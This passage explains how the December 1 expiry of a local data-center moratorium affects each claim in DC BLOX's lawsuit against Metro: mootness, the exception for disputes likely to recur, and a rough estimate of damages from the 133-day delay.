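The moratorium ended on December 1, two days before the board's hearing. Federal courts can decide only live disputes, so its expiration affects each of the company's requests differently.

| What DC BLOX asked for | Position after December 1 |
|---|---|
| Order striking down the moratorium | Probably moot, because the moratorium no longer restricts anyone |
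| Order to resume processing permits | Probably moot as a challenge to the moratorium; the zoning rules are now the obstacle |
| Order against the new zoning rules | Not moot, because the rules remain in force |
| Damages | Not moot, because the company says it has already lost money |

Courts sometimes decide a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and would again end too quickly for a ruling. DC BLOX could argue that a moratorium of a few months will often expire before a judge can rule on it. But the company would also have to show a reasonable expectation that Metro would impose another one on it, and the council now has permanent rules that keep data centers off the site.

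The damages claim survives the moratorium's expiry but is difficult to separate from the vesting dispute. The council adopted the moratorium and the zoning rules on the same night. If DC BLOX had no vested right, the zoning rules would have stopped the project anyway, and the moratorium may have cost the company nothing. If it did have one, the moratorium delayed a lawful project for 133 days. An 8 percent annual return on the $23 million purchase price would come to roughly $670,000 over that period, less any income the company could have earned from the existing buildings.
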